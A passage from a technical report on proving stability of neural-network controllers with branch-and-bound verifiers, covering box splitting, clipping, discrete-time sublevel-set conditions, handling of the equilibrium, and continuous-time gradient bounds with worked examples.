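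0.225(u − l)² ≤ 0.65l²,

which means that its width can be at most about 1.7 times its distance from 0. The box [0.5, 1] passes easily. The box [0, 0.5] fails, with a bound of about 0.056. Splitting it gives [0.25, 0.5], which passes, and [0, 0.25], which fails. In general the bound on [0, a] is 0.225a². Each halving of a divides it by four, but it never reaches zero, so the search always has one more box to split.

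Choosing a better tangent is not enough, because even the best point of contact on [0, a] only lowers the bound to about 0.017a², which is still positive.

The same thing happens with other plants and controllers. At an equilibrium the next state equals the current one and V is zero, so F is also zero. An upper bound on F over a box that contains the equilibrium therefore can't be negative, and it can be zero only if the relaxations make no error at that point. With a quadratic V, the true margin and the error of the bound both shrink with the square of the distance to the equilibrium, so zooming in doesn't improve the ratio between them. Away from the equilibrium the search succeeds, but the boxes have to be small in proportion to their distance from it.

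More state coordinates make this worse. Once the search has split every coordinate at the equilibrium, 2^d boxes meet there, where d is the number of coordinates, and the search keeps splitting toward the equilibrium in each box without end. The verifier must exempt states very close to the equilibrium, and the choice of exemption affects what the certificate proves.

### Conditions joined by OR and AND

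Suppose F ≤ 0 need not hold at states where V is below 0.0001. The condition to prove is then "F ≤ 0 or V < 0.0001". α,β-CROWN bounds F and V together and discards a box if either condition holds throughout it.

In the halving loop, V < 0.0001 means that x lies within 0.01 of the equilibrium. On the right-hand side the search now ends at [0, 1/128], where V is at most about 0.00006:

| Boxes on the right-hand side | Number | Outcome |
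|---|---|---|
| [0, 1], [0, 1/2], … , [0, 1/64] | 7 | Split |
| [1/2, 1], [1/4, 1/2], … , [1/128, 1/64] | 7 | Proved, because F ≤ 0 |
| [0, 1/128] | 1 | Excused, because V < 0.0001 |

The left-hand side has the same 15 boxes, and the starting box brings the total to 31. Of these, 16 are leaves, boxes that the search did not need to split. Halving the excused radius would add only four boxes. A uniform grid as fine as the smallest box would have 256 cells.

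Looser bounds would make the search longer. With plain interval arithmetic, a box passes only if its upper limit is at most about 1.45 times its lower limit, so [0.5, 1] fails and needs two further splits. The whole search then takes 87 boxes instead of 31.

The OR rule can fail on a box even when every state in it satisfies one of the two conditions. In the box [0, 1/64], states below 0.01 are exempt and V decreases fast enough at the rest, but neither condition holds throughout the box, so the search has to split it. The same happens along the edge of the sublevel set S, where V = ρ. A box that straddles this edge passes whole only if F ≤ 0 also holds at its states outside S. Otherwise, the search has to split it.

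The program puts each condition joined by AND on the stack separately and finishes when all of them are gone. The stability condition over a box combines AND and OR. Either V must decrease and the next state must stay in the box, or V must be at least ρ. This is equivalent to a list of simpler statements, all of which must hold: "V decreases, or V ≥ ρ", and, for each side of the box, "the next state is on the right side of this limit, or V ≥ ρ". With d coordinates there are 2d limits, so the list has 5 entries for the pendulum and 17 for the eight-state quadrotor. Any combination of AND and OR can be written as such a list, which is called conjunctive normal form. Shi and colleagues instead put all the conditions into one number, adding up the violations of those joined by AND and taking the smaller of two violations for OR.

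### Choosing the coordinate to split

The simplest rule cuts a box across its longest edge. A second rule, which Li and colleagues usually prefer, uses the linear bound that the program has just computed. If that bound has slope aᵢ along coordinate i, and the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the rule splits the coordinate with the largest

|aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ).

This product is the amount by which the linear bound varies across the box. Suppose a box is 4 wide in the first coordinate and 1 wide in the second, and the slopes are 0.1 and 2. The longest-edge rule splits the first coordinate. The second rule compares the products, 0.4 and 2, and splits the second coordinate. Even if the slopes stayed the same after the cut, splitting the second coordinate would lower the bound by 1 in one of the two halves, compared with 0.2 for splitting the first.

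The second rule also has the advantage of not depending on units. The longest-edge rule compares meters with radians per second, so switching from radians to degrees would change which edges it splits. The second rule avoids this by multiplying by the slope, which puts every coordinate on the scale of F.

Neither rule is best in every case. The slope measures how the bound varies, but much of the gain from a split comes from tighter relaxations. On [−1, 1], the halving loop's linear bound is flat because the relaxations are symmetric about 0, so the slope rule gives x a score of zero even though x needs to be split. With a single coordinate there is no other choice, but with several, the rule could pass over a coordinate that needs splitting. Always cutting the longest edge at least ensures that every side eventually shrinks.

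*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes the ideal splitting rule as the one that minimizes the total time spent computing bounds, and says that the number of subproblems is often a good approximation of this time. The approximation is poor when a method spends much more time on each subproblem, as some of the methods below do.

### Splitting on neurons instead of states

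Most work on neural-network verification concerns networks with too many inputs for input splitting to be practical. Halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small image classifier once would produce 2^3072 boxes. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) adds that the inputs often interact so strongly that a verifier has to split several of them before the bound improves.

Verifiers for such networks split on unstable ReLU neurons. One subproblem covers the network inputs that make the neuron's input negative, and the other covers those that make it positive, so the neuron causes no error in either. The boundary between the two cases can run diagonally through the box, so, as *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* points out, one split can divide several input coordinates at once.

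Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron's input, the network is a linear function and the remaining problem is easy. A network with N neurons has up to 2^N combinations of signs, but the search rarely has to check them all. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that verifiers recompute the range of each neuron's input as they search. A neuron whose input cannot change sign within the current subproblem needs no split.

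A diagonal cut leaves pieces that are not boxes, so the ordinary backward pass cannot use the split directly. β-CROWN solves this with a multiplier. In the subproblem where the neuron's input z is at least 0, F is at most F + βz for any β ≥ 0. The verifier bounds F + βz from above over the whole box, which gives a valid upper bound on F where z ≥ 0, and adjusts β by gradient steps to make this bound as low as possible. GenBaB, the method of Shi, Jin and colleagues, extends the idea to other nonlinear operations. It splits the input range of a sine or a product at a chosen point and computes new relaxations on each side.

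The halving loop shows why splitting only on ReLU neurons can fail for a closed loop. Splitting on the first neuron splits the domain at x = 0, which leaves neither neuron unstable. The bound on [0, 1] is still 0.225 because the remaining error comes from the squares in V, so the verifier can't complete the proof by splitting more neurons. Plants contain many nonlinear operations like these squares. GenBaB would have to split them one by one, whereas a smaller box of states narrows the range of every operation in the graph at once.

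*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives a similar argument for plain networks. Smaller input ranges make it easy to tighten the ranges in all layers, while splitting on a neuron may not tighten the ranges in earlier layers. In the paper's experiments, input splitting was highly effective on small problems with few inputs. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) adds that input splitting works with any activation function. Splitting on neurons cannot give a complete verifier for smooth functions such as tanh, because they have no linear pieces.

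Splitting on states also suits small control systems because they have far fewer state coordinates than neurons. Shi and colleagues' neural Lyapunov function for the pendulum has 40 hidden neurons, and F contains it twice, at the present state and at the next. Those 80 neurons alone have up to 2^80 combinations of signs, or about 10^24, while the pendulum has two state coordinates. α,β-CROWN normally splits on neurons, but Yang and colleagues set it to split on states for their Lyapunov proofs.

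### Cutting away part of a box

When verification fails on a box, the linear bound often still proves part of it. On [0, 1] the halving loop's bound is −0.65x + 0.225, which is negative for every x above about 0.346, so that part is already proved. Ordinary branch-and-bound still splits the box at 0.5. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the bound to cut off the proved part, which leaves [0, 0.346]. Each further pass shrinks the box by the same factor. The search reaches the excused region after five cuts on each side and needs bounds on 13 boxes instead of 31.

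When the state has several coordinates, the remaining states seldom form a box. Suppose the bound on F over a square with both coordinates between 0 and 1 is x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. The states still in doubt are those with x₁ + 2x₂ > 2, which form a triangle. Relaxed clipping, the one of Zhou and colleagues' two methods that takes less computation, replaces this triangle with the smallest box around it. It finds the range left for each coordinate by setting the others to the values that make that range widest. With x₁ = 1, x₂ must exceed 0.5, so the method removes the lower half of the square. With x₂ = 1, x₁ can be anything above 0, so it removes nothing more.

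The general formula is short. If the bound is a·x + c, and M is the largest value that the terms of the other coordinates can reach together, then a state still in doubt must satisfy

aᵢxᵢ > −c − M.

Clipping raises the lower limit of xᵢ if aᵢ is positive and reduces its upper limit if aᵢ is negative, without requiring a search. The program splits a box before clipping, so each half uses the bound from the box it came from. If clipping leaves nothing of a half, the program discards it without computing another bound.

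The other method, complete clipping, keeps the exact triangle and uses it to tighten the ranges of quantities inside the network. Suppose a neuron's input is x₁ + x₂. Its lower limit is 0 over the original square and 0.5 over the clipped box, but over the triangle it is 1. To find this value, the program uses a multiplier, as β-CROWN does. On the triangle, x₁ + x₂ is at least

x₁ + x₂ + β(2 − x₁ − 2x₂)

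for any β ≥ 0, and setting β = 0.5 turns this into 0.5x₁ + 1, which is never below 1. The best β always lies at 0 or at a value where one of the coefficients changes sign, so the program only has to compare a few candidates. When there are several cuts, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues report that a round of this takes 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy.

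The tests of both methods used three sets of problems from the annual verification competition: Lyapunov conditions for neural controllers, aircraft collision avoidance, and networks used inside computer systems. The table gives the number of boxes and the total time.

| Problem set | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov conditions | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
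| Collision avoidance | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the Lyapunov conditions, complete clipping reduced the number of boxes by 96 percent but the running time by only 27 percent, because each box took about twenty times as long. On the third set, it halved the number of boxes but nearly doubled the running time.

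Complete clipping seems to work better on small control networks than on large ones. In a separate test on Lyapunov conditions, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of neurons they clipped, and the time fell steadily as the share rose, from 13.4 seconds with none clipped to 7.7 seconds with all clipped. On an image classifier, clipping every neuron roughly doubled the average time.

Clipping matters most on hard problems. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. It took 58 hours and 2.6 billion boxes with relaxed clipping, and 22 hours and 1.1 billion boxes with complete clipping. For a second quadrotor problem with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. The proof for the first problem covers only a thin shell of states with V between 0.2 and 0.20001. Such a proof can help show that trajectories do not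 cross the shell outward, but it does not cover the states inside.

Bounds can also be tightened with cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that link several neurons and rule out combinations of values that cannot occur. In the halving loop, the separate relaxations of the two neurons allow r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0 at x = 0, although both must be 0 there. The condition r₁ − r₂ = x is always true and excludes this combination. Adding it tightens the bounds on the next state to exactly 0.5x on all of [−1, 1], without a split.

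α,β-CROWN has two extensions of this kind. GCP-CROWN includes general cutting planes in the bound propagation, and BICCOS derives new ones from what the search has already learned in other branches. On one set of image-classification problems, where at most 29 properties were provable, Zhou and colleagues proved 20 with β-CROWN, 25 with BICCOS and 27 with BICCOS and clipping together. They did not try cutting planes on the control problems.

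### Growth with the number of state coordinates

Halving the cell width of a d-dimensional grid multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, so four halvings turn one box into 256 cells in two dimensions, about 17 million in six and 4.3 billion in eight. Branch-and-bound produces fewer boxes than a grid because it makes small boxes only where they are needed, but the number of boxes still rises steeply.

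Shi and colleagues published the number of boxes that α,β-CROWN visited for each of their systems. Their training method had already cut the region into boxes and proved most of them, and the verifier started from those boxes rather than from the whole region.

| System | State coordinates | Boxes from training | Share proved without more splitting | Boxes visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
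| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 12 | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 2.3 million | 99.91% | 14,196 | 2.2 s |
| Pendulum with estimated state | 4 | 3.4 million | 99.7% | 134,187 | 5.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3.8 million | 99.95% | 17,940 | 2.7 s |
| PVTOL | 6 | 19.0 million | 95.6% | 40.6 million | 16 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 29.0 million | 95.6% | 154.4 million | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor with estimated state | 8 | 20.4 million | 94.0% | 2.7 billion | 0.8 h |

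The proof for the first pendulum therefore depends on the tens of thousands of boxes from training as well as the 12 boxes. For the eight-state quadrotor, the verifier finished when it started from the training boxes, but had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the whole region.

The number of boxes visited for each box that training left unproved is a better measure of how hard the leftover boxes were. It was roughly 7 to 13 for the weak pendulum and the four-state systems, about 50 for the PVTOL, 120 for the six-state quadrotor and 2,200 for the eight-state one. The number of coordinates accounts for only part of this variation, since the systems also differ in their equations and in the size of the certified region. The PVTOL and the six-state quadrotor have equally large starting boxes, but the search visited almost four times as many boxes for the quadrotor.

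The verifier examined 2.7 billion boxes in 0.8 hours, or nearly a million per second. If looser bounds had forced one more halving of every coordinate throughout the eight-state proof, the search would have taken 256 times as long, or more than eight days. Shi and colleagues list the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation of their work and suggest that training for larger systems might split on the network's internal activations as well as on the states.

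## Checking stability in discrete time

Lyapunov's theorem requires V to decrease only on the set S that the certificate covers, usually a sublevel set V < ρ. S is an ellipsoid if V is quadratic and can have almost any shape if V is a neural network, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. An engineer therefore has to replace the statement about S with one about a box B that contains it. The choice of statement affects the size of the certified region and whether the proof succeeds.

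### The two-step method

Older methods first prove F ≤ 0 at every state in B, ignoring S. They then set ρ to the smallest value of V on the edge of B and certify the states in B where V is below ρ. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) defines stability on a sublevel set, but its program computes the largest violation over a whole region with flat sides, such as a box, and accepts the certificate if that maximum is zero.

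Proving the decrease over all of B can be impossible even when the controller works well near the equilibrium. One example, which this report calls the runaway loop, has the plant x⁺ = 2x + u, whose state doubles at every step without control, and the controller u = −1.5x, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. For x between −2/3 and 2/3, it behaves like the halving loop, x⁺ = 0.5x. For larger positive x, the control is clipped to −1, so x⁺ = 2x − 1, which sends 0.9 to 0.8 but 1.1 to 1.2. The region of attraction is therefore the interval between −1 and 1.

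No V can pass the first step on the box [−2, 2], because x = 1 is a fixed point of the loop. V does not change there, so F = κV, which is positive. A cycle in the box causes the same problem, because V cannot decrease at every step around it. The engineer has to shrink the box until it contains no such states.

The second drawback is a smaller certified region. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a two-dimensional plant x⁺ = x + 0.1u, the controller u = −x and V = |x|², the squared distance from the origin. B is the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and κ is 0.1. The closed loop multiplies every state by 0.9, so F = −0.09|x|² and the first step succeeds on the whole square. The smallest value of V on the edge is 1, at the middle of each side, so the second step certifies only the disc of radius 1. The disc covers 79 percent of the square, although the states in the corners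 converge too.

The loss grows quickly with the number of coordinates, because each added coordinate moves the corners of a cube farther from its center while the ball inside keeps the same radius. The old method can still certify the corners if it starts from a larger box whose inscribed ball covers the original box. But the verifier then has far more volume to check, and V has to decrease throughout it.

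| State coordinates | Share of the box inside the ball | Volume of the larger box, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2 |
| 4 | 31% | 16 |
| 6 | 8% | 216 |
| 8 | 1.6% | 4,096 |

These figures are for a V whose sublevel sets are round. If V were the largest absolute value of any coordinate, its sublevel sets would be cubes and the old method would lose nothing. The loss therefore depends on how closely V's sublevel sets match the shape of the box.

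The two-step method also has a gap in discrete time, because the state can jump out of the box to a place where V is small again. Suppose V is |x| on the box [−1, 1] but falls to 0.2 at x = 3, as it might if V is a network trained only on the box. A closed loop that sends 0.8 to 3 satisfies the decrease condition at 0.8, yet it takes the state outside the box, where the method doesn't check the condition. A quadratic V rules this out, since its sublevel set is a single piece that lies inside the box. Yang and colleagues point out that for other functions, the certified set may not be forward invariant.

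### A condition that exempts the rest of the box

Yang and colleagues define S as the states in B where V is below ρ, without requiring the whole sublevel set to fit inside the box. The verifier then has to prove that every state x in B satisfies

(F(x) ≤ 0 and g(x) is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

Assume V is zero at x* and positive everywhere else in B. At any state in S, V is below ρ, so the first alternative must hold. The next state is then in B with V still below ρ, so it is also in S. Lyapunov's theorem then gives convergence to x* from every state in S.

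Checking the box B instead of S does not make the test stricter. If every state in S has F ≤ 0 and a next state in B, then the condition holds throughout B, because every state of B outside S has V ≥ ρ and so satisfies it.

In the square example, each step brings both coordinates closer to zero, so the next state is always in the square and the condition holds for every ρ. The maximum of V on the square is 2, at the corners, so any ρ above 2 certifies the whole square.

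For the runaway loop on [−2, 2], take V = x² and κ = 0.1. F is at most zero for |x| up to about 0.951, so the condition holds for ρ up to about 0.905. The second equilibrium, at 1, no longer matters because V is above ρ there. The certificate covers the interval from about −0.951 to 0.951, which is slightly smaller than the true region of attraction because V falls by less than 10 percent per step near 1. Reducing κ to 0.01 extends the interval to about 0.995 on each side.

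Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, had already defined a sublevel set cut off by the edge of a region and required the next state to stay in the region. But they also required V to decrease at every state of the region outside a small neighborhood of the equilibrium. Exempting states with V ≥ ρ from this requirement is new.

### Finding the largest ρ

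A larger ρ certifies more states but exempts fewer from the condition. If the condition holds for one value of ρ, it also holds for every smaller value, so bisection can find the threshold. Yang and colleagues start from an estimate, which may come from training. If the verifier proves the condition, they multiply ρ by a fixed factor until a proof fails. Otherwise, they divide ρ by that factor until a proof succeeds. They then test the midpoint between the largest value that passed and the smallest that failed, and repeat until these two values are close enough.

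Starting from 0.5 with a factor of 2, the search on the runaway loop passes at 0.5 and fails at 1. It then passes at 0.75 and 0.875 and fails at 0.9375 and 0.906, so the threshold lies between 0.875 and 0.906. In the square example no value fails, so the search also needs an upper limit. Once ρ exceeds the largest value of V on the box, S is the whole box and cannot grow.

The bisection treats an answer of "unknown" as a failure, so the final ρ may be lower than the true threshold. The certificate is still valid because the verifier has proved the condition for that value. Each test is a separate run of the verifier, so the total time grows with the number of tests. Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, report that restarting α,β-CROWN at each bisection step took most of their verification time.

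### Evidence from the benchmark systems

In the clearest test of the new condition, Yang and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' code to train controllers and Lyapunov functions for the pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle, then certified the same networks with both conditions. The new condition gave a larger region for both systems, and since the networks were identical, the gain comes entirely from the condition. The old regions touch the edge of the box at a single point, while the new ones touch it along whole stretches.

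When Yang and colleagues also trained their own networks, the certified regions contained those of three earlier methods on both systems. We can learn less about the condition from this comparison, because the training differed too. Two of the earlier methods also used much smaller regions. Yang and colleagues used a box of ±12 for the pendulum and ±3 for the vehicle, as did Wu and colleagues. The two methods used discs of radius 6 and 4 for the pendulum, and 1.5 and 0.8 for the vehicle.

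The pendulum in these comparisons is fairly easy to control, because its motor can produce about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal. Yang and colleagues also certified controllers for a motor with only 2 percent more torque than needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, some with a neural V and some with a quadratic V. They consider quadratic functions easier to train and interpret, and neural ones more flexible.

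For the six-state planar quadrotor, training with the new condition produced a controller that α,β-CROWN certified in 1.1 hours. When training aimed at the old condition, gradient search always found counterexamples, so there was no point in running the verifier. The new condition also succeeded where the old one failed for the quadrotor with an estimated state.

The size of the box helps explain this. It includes states in which the quadrotor is falling at 4 meters per second while tilted by 90 degrees, so its rotors push sideways and cannot hold it up. The old condition requires V to decrease even in those states. It can still succeed for quadrotors on other problems. In 2021, Dai and colleagues used it to certify planar and three-dimensional quadrotors, with a neural network in place of the equations of motion.

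### The equilibrium

The exemption for V ≥ ρ does not help near x*, where V is close to zero, so the search still stalls there. The condition V > 0 has the same problem, because V is also zero at x*. Yang and colleagues avoid it by making V positive by construction. Their neural design is

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is a network, R is a matrix that training adjusts, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of the coordinates. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at x*.

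Dai and colleagues had used a similar formula without the absolute value around the network term. A ReLU network is usually linear close to x*, so φ(x) − φ(x*) is negative on one side of x*. If this difference is 0.3x near x* = 0, for example, adding 0.5|x| makes the sum at least 0.2|x|, which is positive away from 0. But further from x*, the network term may be negative enough to outweigh the added term, so Dai and colleagues had to verify that V was positive as well as that it decreased.

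#### Splitting at the equilibrium

Construction does not solve the problem for F, so Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favor cuts through x*. The halving loop shows why this can help if V = x² is replaced with V = |x|. After a cut at 0, every operation is linear on [0, 1], and the bound is exactly F = 0.5x − 0.9x = −0.4x. Its maximum is 0, so the box passes, and so does its mirror image. The proof needs only three boxes and no exemption. With V = x², the same cut was not enough because the verifier still had to replace curves with lines.

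The cut must pass exactly through the equilibrium. A search that starts from [−1, 2] and always halves its boxes never cuts at 0, so the check fails on the box that contains 0 in its interior, however small that box becomes. With several coordinates, the kinks in V may also run diagonally through the boxes, so a cut through x* does not remove every kink.

#### A small tolerance

A simpler remedy is to require F ≤ δ for a small positive δ. In one of their code examples, Li and colleagues use δ = 10⁻⁶ and κ = 0.1. For the halving loop with V = x², the search then ends after 39 boxes. But the inequality now only gives

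V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶.

Applying it repeatedly, and assuming that the trajectory stays in the region, gives

V(x_t) ≤ 0.9^t V(x₀) + 10⁻⁶(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) ≤ 0.9^t V(x₀) + 10⁻⁵.

Only the first term goes to zero, so the proof shows convergence only to the set where V ≤ δ/κ, which is 10⁻⁵ here. With V = x², this set extends about 0.003 on each side of the equilibrium. A closed loop that came to rest at 0.003 instead of 0 would pass the check, since F would be 0.1 × 0.003² = 9 × 10⁻⁷ there, below the tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Without κ, the check would not prove convergence with any such tolerance, because V could rise by up to 10⁻⁶ at every step.

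Whether a tolerance is small depends on the scale of V. For example, the overpowered motor makes the state alternate between x and −x forever. This system fails the check with V = x² but passes everywhere on [−1, 1] with V = 10⁻⁶x², because F is then at most 10⁻⁷. The result is true but useless, because V ≤ 10⁻⁵ already holds at every state in the box.

#### An excluded neighborhood

Another common remedy, which also avoids numerical problems, is to check the conditions only outside a small neighborhood of x*. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) excludes a ball to prevent underflow, where numbers become too small for the computer to represent. In continuous time, *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives a related reason for treating the neighborhood separately: V and its rate of change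 are so small there that numerical errors can give them the wrong sign.

Wu and colleagues worked out what such a check proves. They exclude the states whose coordinates are all smaller than ε and require V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ per step everywhere else in the region. V cannot become negative, so a trajectory that starts at x₀ in the certified set must reach the excluded neighborhood within about V(x₀)/ζ steps. It may leave again, because the check does not cover the neighborhood, but one step can move it only a limited distance, so V stays below c₂ε from then on. The trajectory also keeps returning to the neighborhood.

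The constant c₂ depends on how much the plant, the controller and V can amplify a change in their inputs. If they can amplify it by factors of up to 2, 5 and 10, and the controller gives exactly the right input at x*, then c₂ is 100. Excluding a neighborhood of size ε = 0.01 then guarantees only that V ends up below 1. A smaller ε lowers this bound, and Wu and colleagues prove that a small enough ε keeps the trajectory as close to x* as desired.

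If the excluded set is a sublevel set V < c, the verifier can check separately that no state in it moves to a state with V above c. This inequality holds with a margin at x*, because V is zero there and c is positive, so the search does not stall. For the halving loop with c = 0.0001, V is at most 0.000025 after a step from inside the excluded set.

Excluding states can also lead to mistakes. Wu and colleagues presented their controller for the PVTOL aircraft as the first provably stable one that an automated method had found for that system. They meant to check the states whose largest coordinate, in absolute value, was between 0.1 and 1. Yang and colleagues found that the code applied the lower limit to the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with at least one coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1. Those states make up 47 percent of the six-dimensional box. After Wu and colleagues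 corrected the code, it could no longer finish training a controller for the aircraft.

#### A local linear analysis

To prove convergence to x* itself, an engineer can handle the neighborhood with algebra and leave the rest to the verifier. Serry and colleagues place x* at 0 and write the system as Ax + h(x), where the matrix A describes its linear behavior at the equilibrium and h is the remainder. If the linear part is stable, then for any positive definite matrix Q the equation

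AᵀPA − P = −Q

has a positive definite solution P. Under the linear part alone, the quadratic function V_P = xᵀPx then falls by exactly xᵀQx at every step. The remainder is at most proportional to |x|², so it changes V_P by terms of third order and higher. Close enough to the equilibrium, the second-order decrease is larger. A limit on the second derivatives of the system gives an explicit level c₁ below which V_P is certain to decrease.

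For example, add x² to the halving loop, so that x⁺ = 0.5x + x². One step changes V = x² by −0.75x² + x³ + x⁴. This change is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 0.5, so we can certify the region V < 0.25 with algebra alone.

Serry and colleagues then use the verifier to extend the region. They first find a larger level c₂ such that V_P decreases by at least a fixed amount at every state where V_P is between c₁ and c₂. This shell does not contain the equilibrium, so the margin no longer vanishes.

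| System | State coordinates | c₁ | c₂ | Growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 1.78 | 11.14 | 6.3 times |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 4.1 times |
| Two-generator power system | 4 | 1.34 | 140.6 | 11,000 times |

The oscillator and the two-machine system also have obstacles, sets of states that the trajectory must avoid. In both, the ellipse at level c₂ just touches an obstacle, so no larger sublevel set of V_P would be safe.

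A neural Lyapunov function W can extend the region. The verifier proves that the set W ≤ w₁ lies inside the ellipsoid, that the ellipsoid lies inside the set W ≤ w₂, and that from any state between the two levels, W decreases by a fixed amount and the next state stays in the box. Any trajectory that starts in the set W ≤ w₂ therefore reaches the ellipsoid in finitely many steps and then converges to x*. In the two-dimensional examples, this produced a larger region than the ellipsoid alone.

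The algebra is part of the proof, so an error in it can invalidate the certificate. Serry and colleagues cite a corrected version of an earlier paper by two of them because the original had errors in its bounds for these ellipsoids. Their method also assumes that the system has continuous second derivatives, which may not hold if a ReLU controller has a kink at x*. If x* instead lies inside a linear piece of the network, as it usually does, the analysis still works within that piece. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) divides the region the same way for continuous-time systems, using a mathematical bound near the equilibrium and a solver for the shell around it.

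## Checking stability in continuous time

Equations of motion usually give a rate of change, ẋ = f(x, π(x)). The stability condition then limits the rate at which V changes along a trajectory, written V̇, and the verifier has to prove that

F(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) + κV(x)

is at most zero. For a continuous version of the halving loop, take the plant ẋ = u and keep the same two neurons. The closed loop is ẋ = −x, which halves the state every 0.69 seconds. With V = x² the gradient is 2x, so V̇ = 2x·(−x) = −2x², and κ = 0.1 gives F = −1.9x².

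In continuous time, the verifier has to bound the gradient of V and then the product of that gradient and the velocity, instead of bounding V at the next state. Linear bounds handle such products poorly, and continuous-time proofs have so far covered systems with fewer dimensions or smaller regions than discrete-time proofs have.

### Adding the gradient to the graph

The verifier computes ∇V with the chain rule. It works back from V through the computation graph and attaches to each operation a new node that computes the local derivative. Li and colleagues request the gradient in their tutorial with a single operator, which auto_LiRPA expands into these nodes. The ordinary backward pass then bounds the extended graph.

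For a neural network, the new nodes have a simple structure. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) points out that a network's derivative is a product of constant weight matrices and diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of the activation functions, so only the slopes depend on the state. With one hidden layer, each component of the gradient is a weighted sum of slopes, which adds no error beyond that of the slopes. With two hidden layers, the slopes of one layer multiply those of the other, and each product needs its own relaxation.

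### Products that should cancel

With d state coordinates, V̇ is a sum of d products, each a gradient component times a velocity component. These terms can be large and of opposite sign even when their sum is small. Consider a system whose trajectories spiral into the origin:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4x₂, ẋ₂ = −4x₁ − x₂.

With V = x₁² + x₂²,

V̇ = 2x₁(−x₁ + 4x₂) + 2x₂(−4x₁ − x₂) = −2x₁² − 2x₂².

The rotation adds 8x₁x₂ to one product and subtracts it from the other, so V̇ doesn't change. But the verifier relaxes each product separately, and the rotation widens the range of both velocities. On the square where both coordinates lie between 1 and 2, V̇ is at most −4. The table shows the upper bounds from the McCormick planes, where y is the gradient component, ranging from a to b, and z is the velocity component, ranging from c to d.

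| Upper plane used for both products | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| cy + bz − bc | 0 | 8 |
| dy + az − ad | −4 | 0 |
| Best weighted average | −4 | −3.3 |

Choosing good weights recovers most of the loss here, but finding them takes extra passes on every box. In a real problem, the gradient and the velocity are also nonlinear, so their relaxation errors carry into the products. Li and colleagues (2025) attribute their difficulty in verifying higher-dimensional systems to loose bounds on these products.

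A Lyapunov function built from ReLUs is linear on each of many polyhedral regions. Its gradient is constant within each region, so only the velocity needs bounds, which avoids the product of two uncertain terms. Yarbrough and colleagues therefore verify each region separately. The gradient does not exist at the kinks between regions, so there they use a one-sided derivative in the direction of motion.

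The difficulty is then the number of regions. For the spiral, suppose the level sets of V are regular polygons instead of circles. The velocity points only 14 degrees inward from the tangent of a circle, so each polygon needs at least 13 sides to prevent trajectories from crossing it outward.

### Tighter bounds for tanh and sigmoid slopes

Li and colleagues (2025) use smooth networks instead. Their V is the sigmoid of a network's output, so it lies between 0 and 1, and its gradient contains the sigmoid's derivative. That derivative equals s(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid's value, and the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh². A verifier could bound both derivatives with existing rules for products and squares, but Li and colleagues found the resulting bounds too loose.

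If the input to a sigmoid lies between −1 and 1, its slope s(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid's output, lies between 0.197 and 0.25. Interval arithmetic treats s and 1 − s as independent and gives a range of 0.072 to 0.534. Even the best average of McCormick planes gives an upper bound of 0.303.

The new relaxation treats the slope as a single function of the input. Both slope functions are bell-shaped. They curve downward around the peak and upward in the tails, and the curvature changes at ±1.32 for the sigmoid and ±0.66 for tanh. The rule depends on where the input range lies:

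- Around the peak, the chord is the lower bound and a tangent is the upper bound.
- In a tail, the chord is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower bound.
- If the range includes a change of curvature, the verifier uses the chord wherever it stays on the correct side of the curve, and otherwise a tangent that does.

On the range from −1 to 1, the chord and the tangent at 0 are both flat and give exactly 0.197 and 0.25.

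### A band between two levels

V̇ is always zero at the equilibrium because the velocity is zero there, so the search stalls as it does in discrete time. Designing V to be positive elsewhere is also harder, because V now has to be differentiable and the formula that Yang and colleagues use in discrete time contains absolute values. Li and colleagues' V uses a sigmoid, which is always positive, so V is not zero even at x*. They therefore leave out a small sublevel set around the equilibrium and check the decrease condition only where V is between c₁ and c₂.

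Let B be the box. In the form given in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the theorem has two conditions:

- at every state in B where V is between c₁ and c₂, V̇ ≤ −κV;
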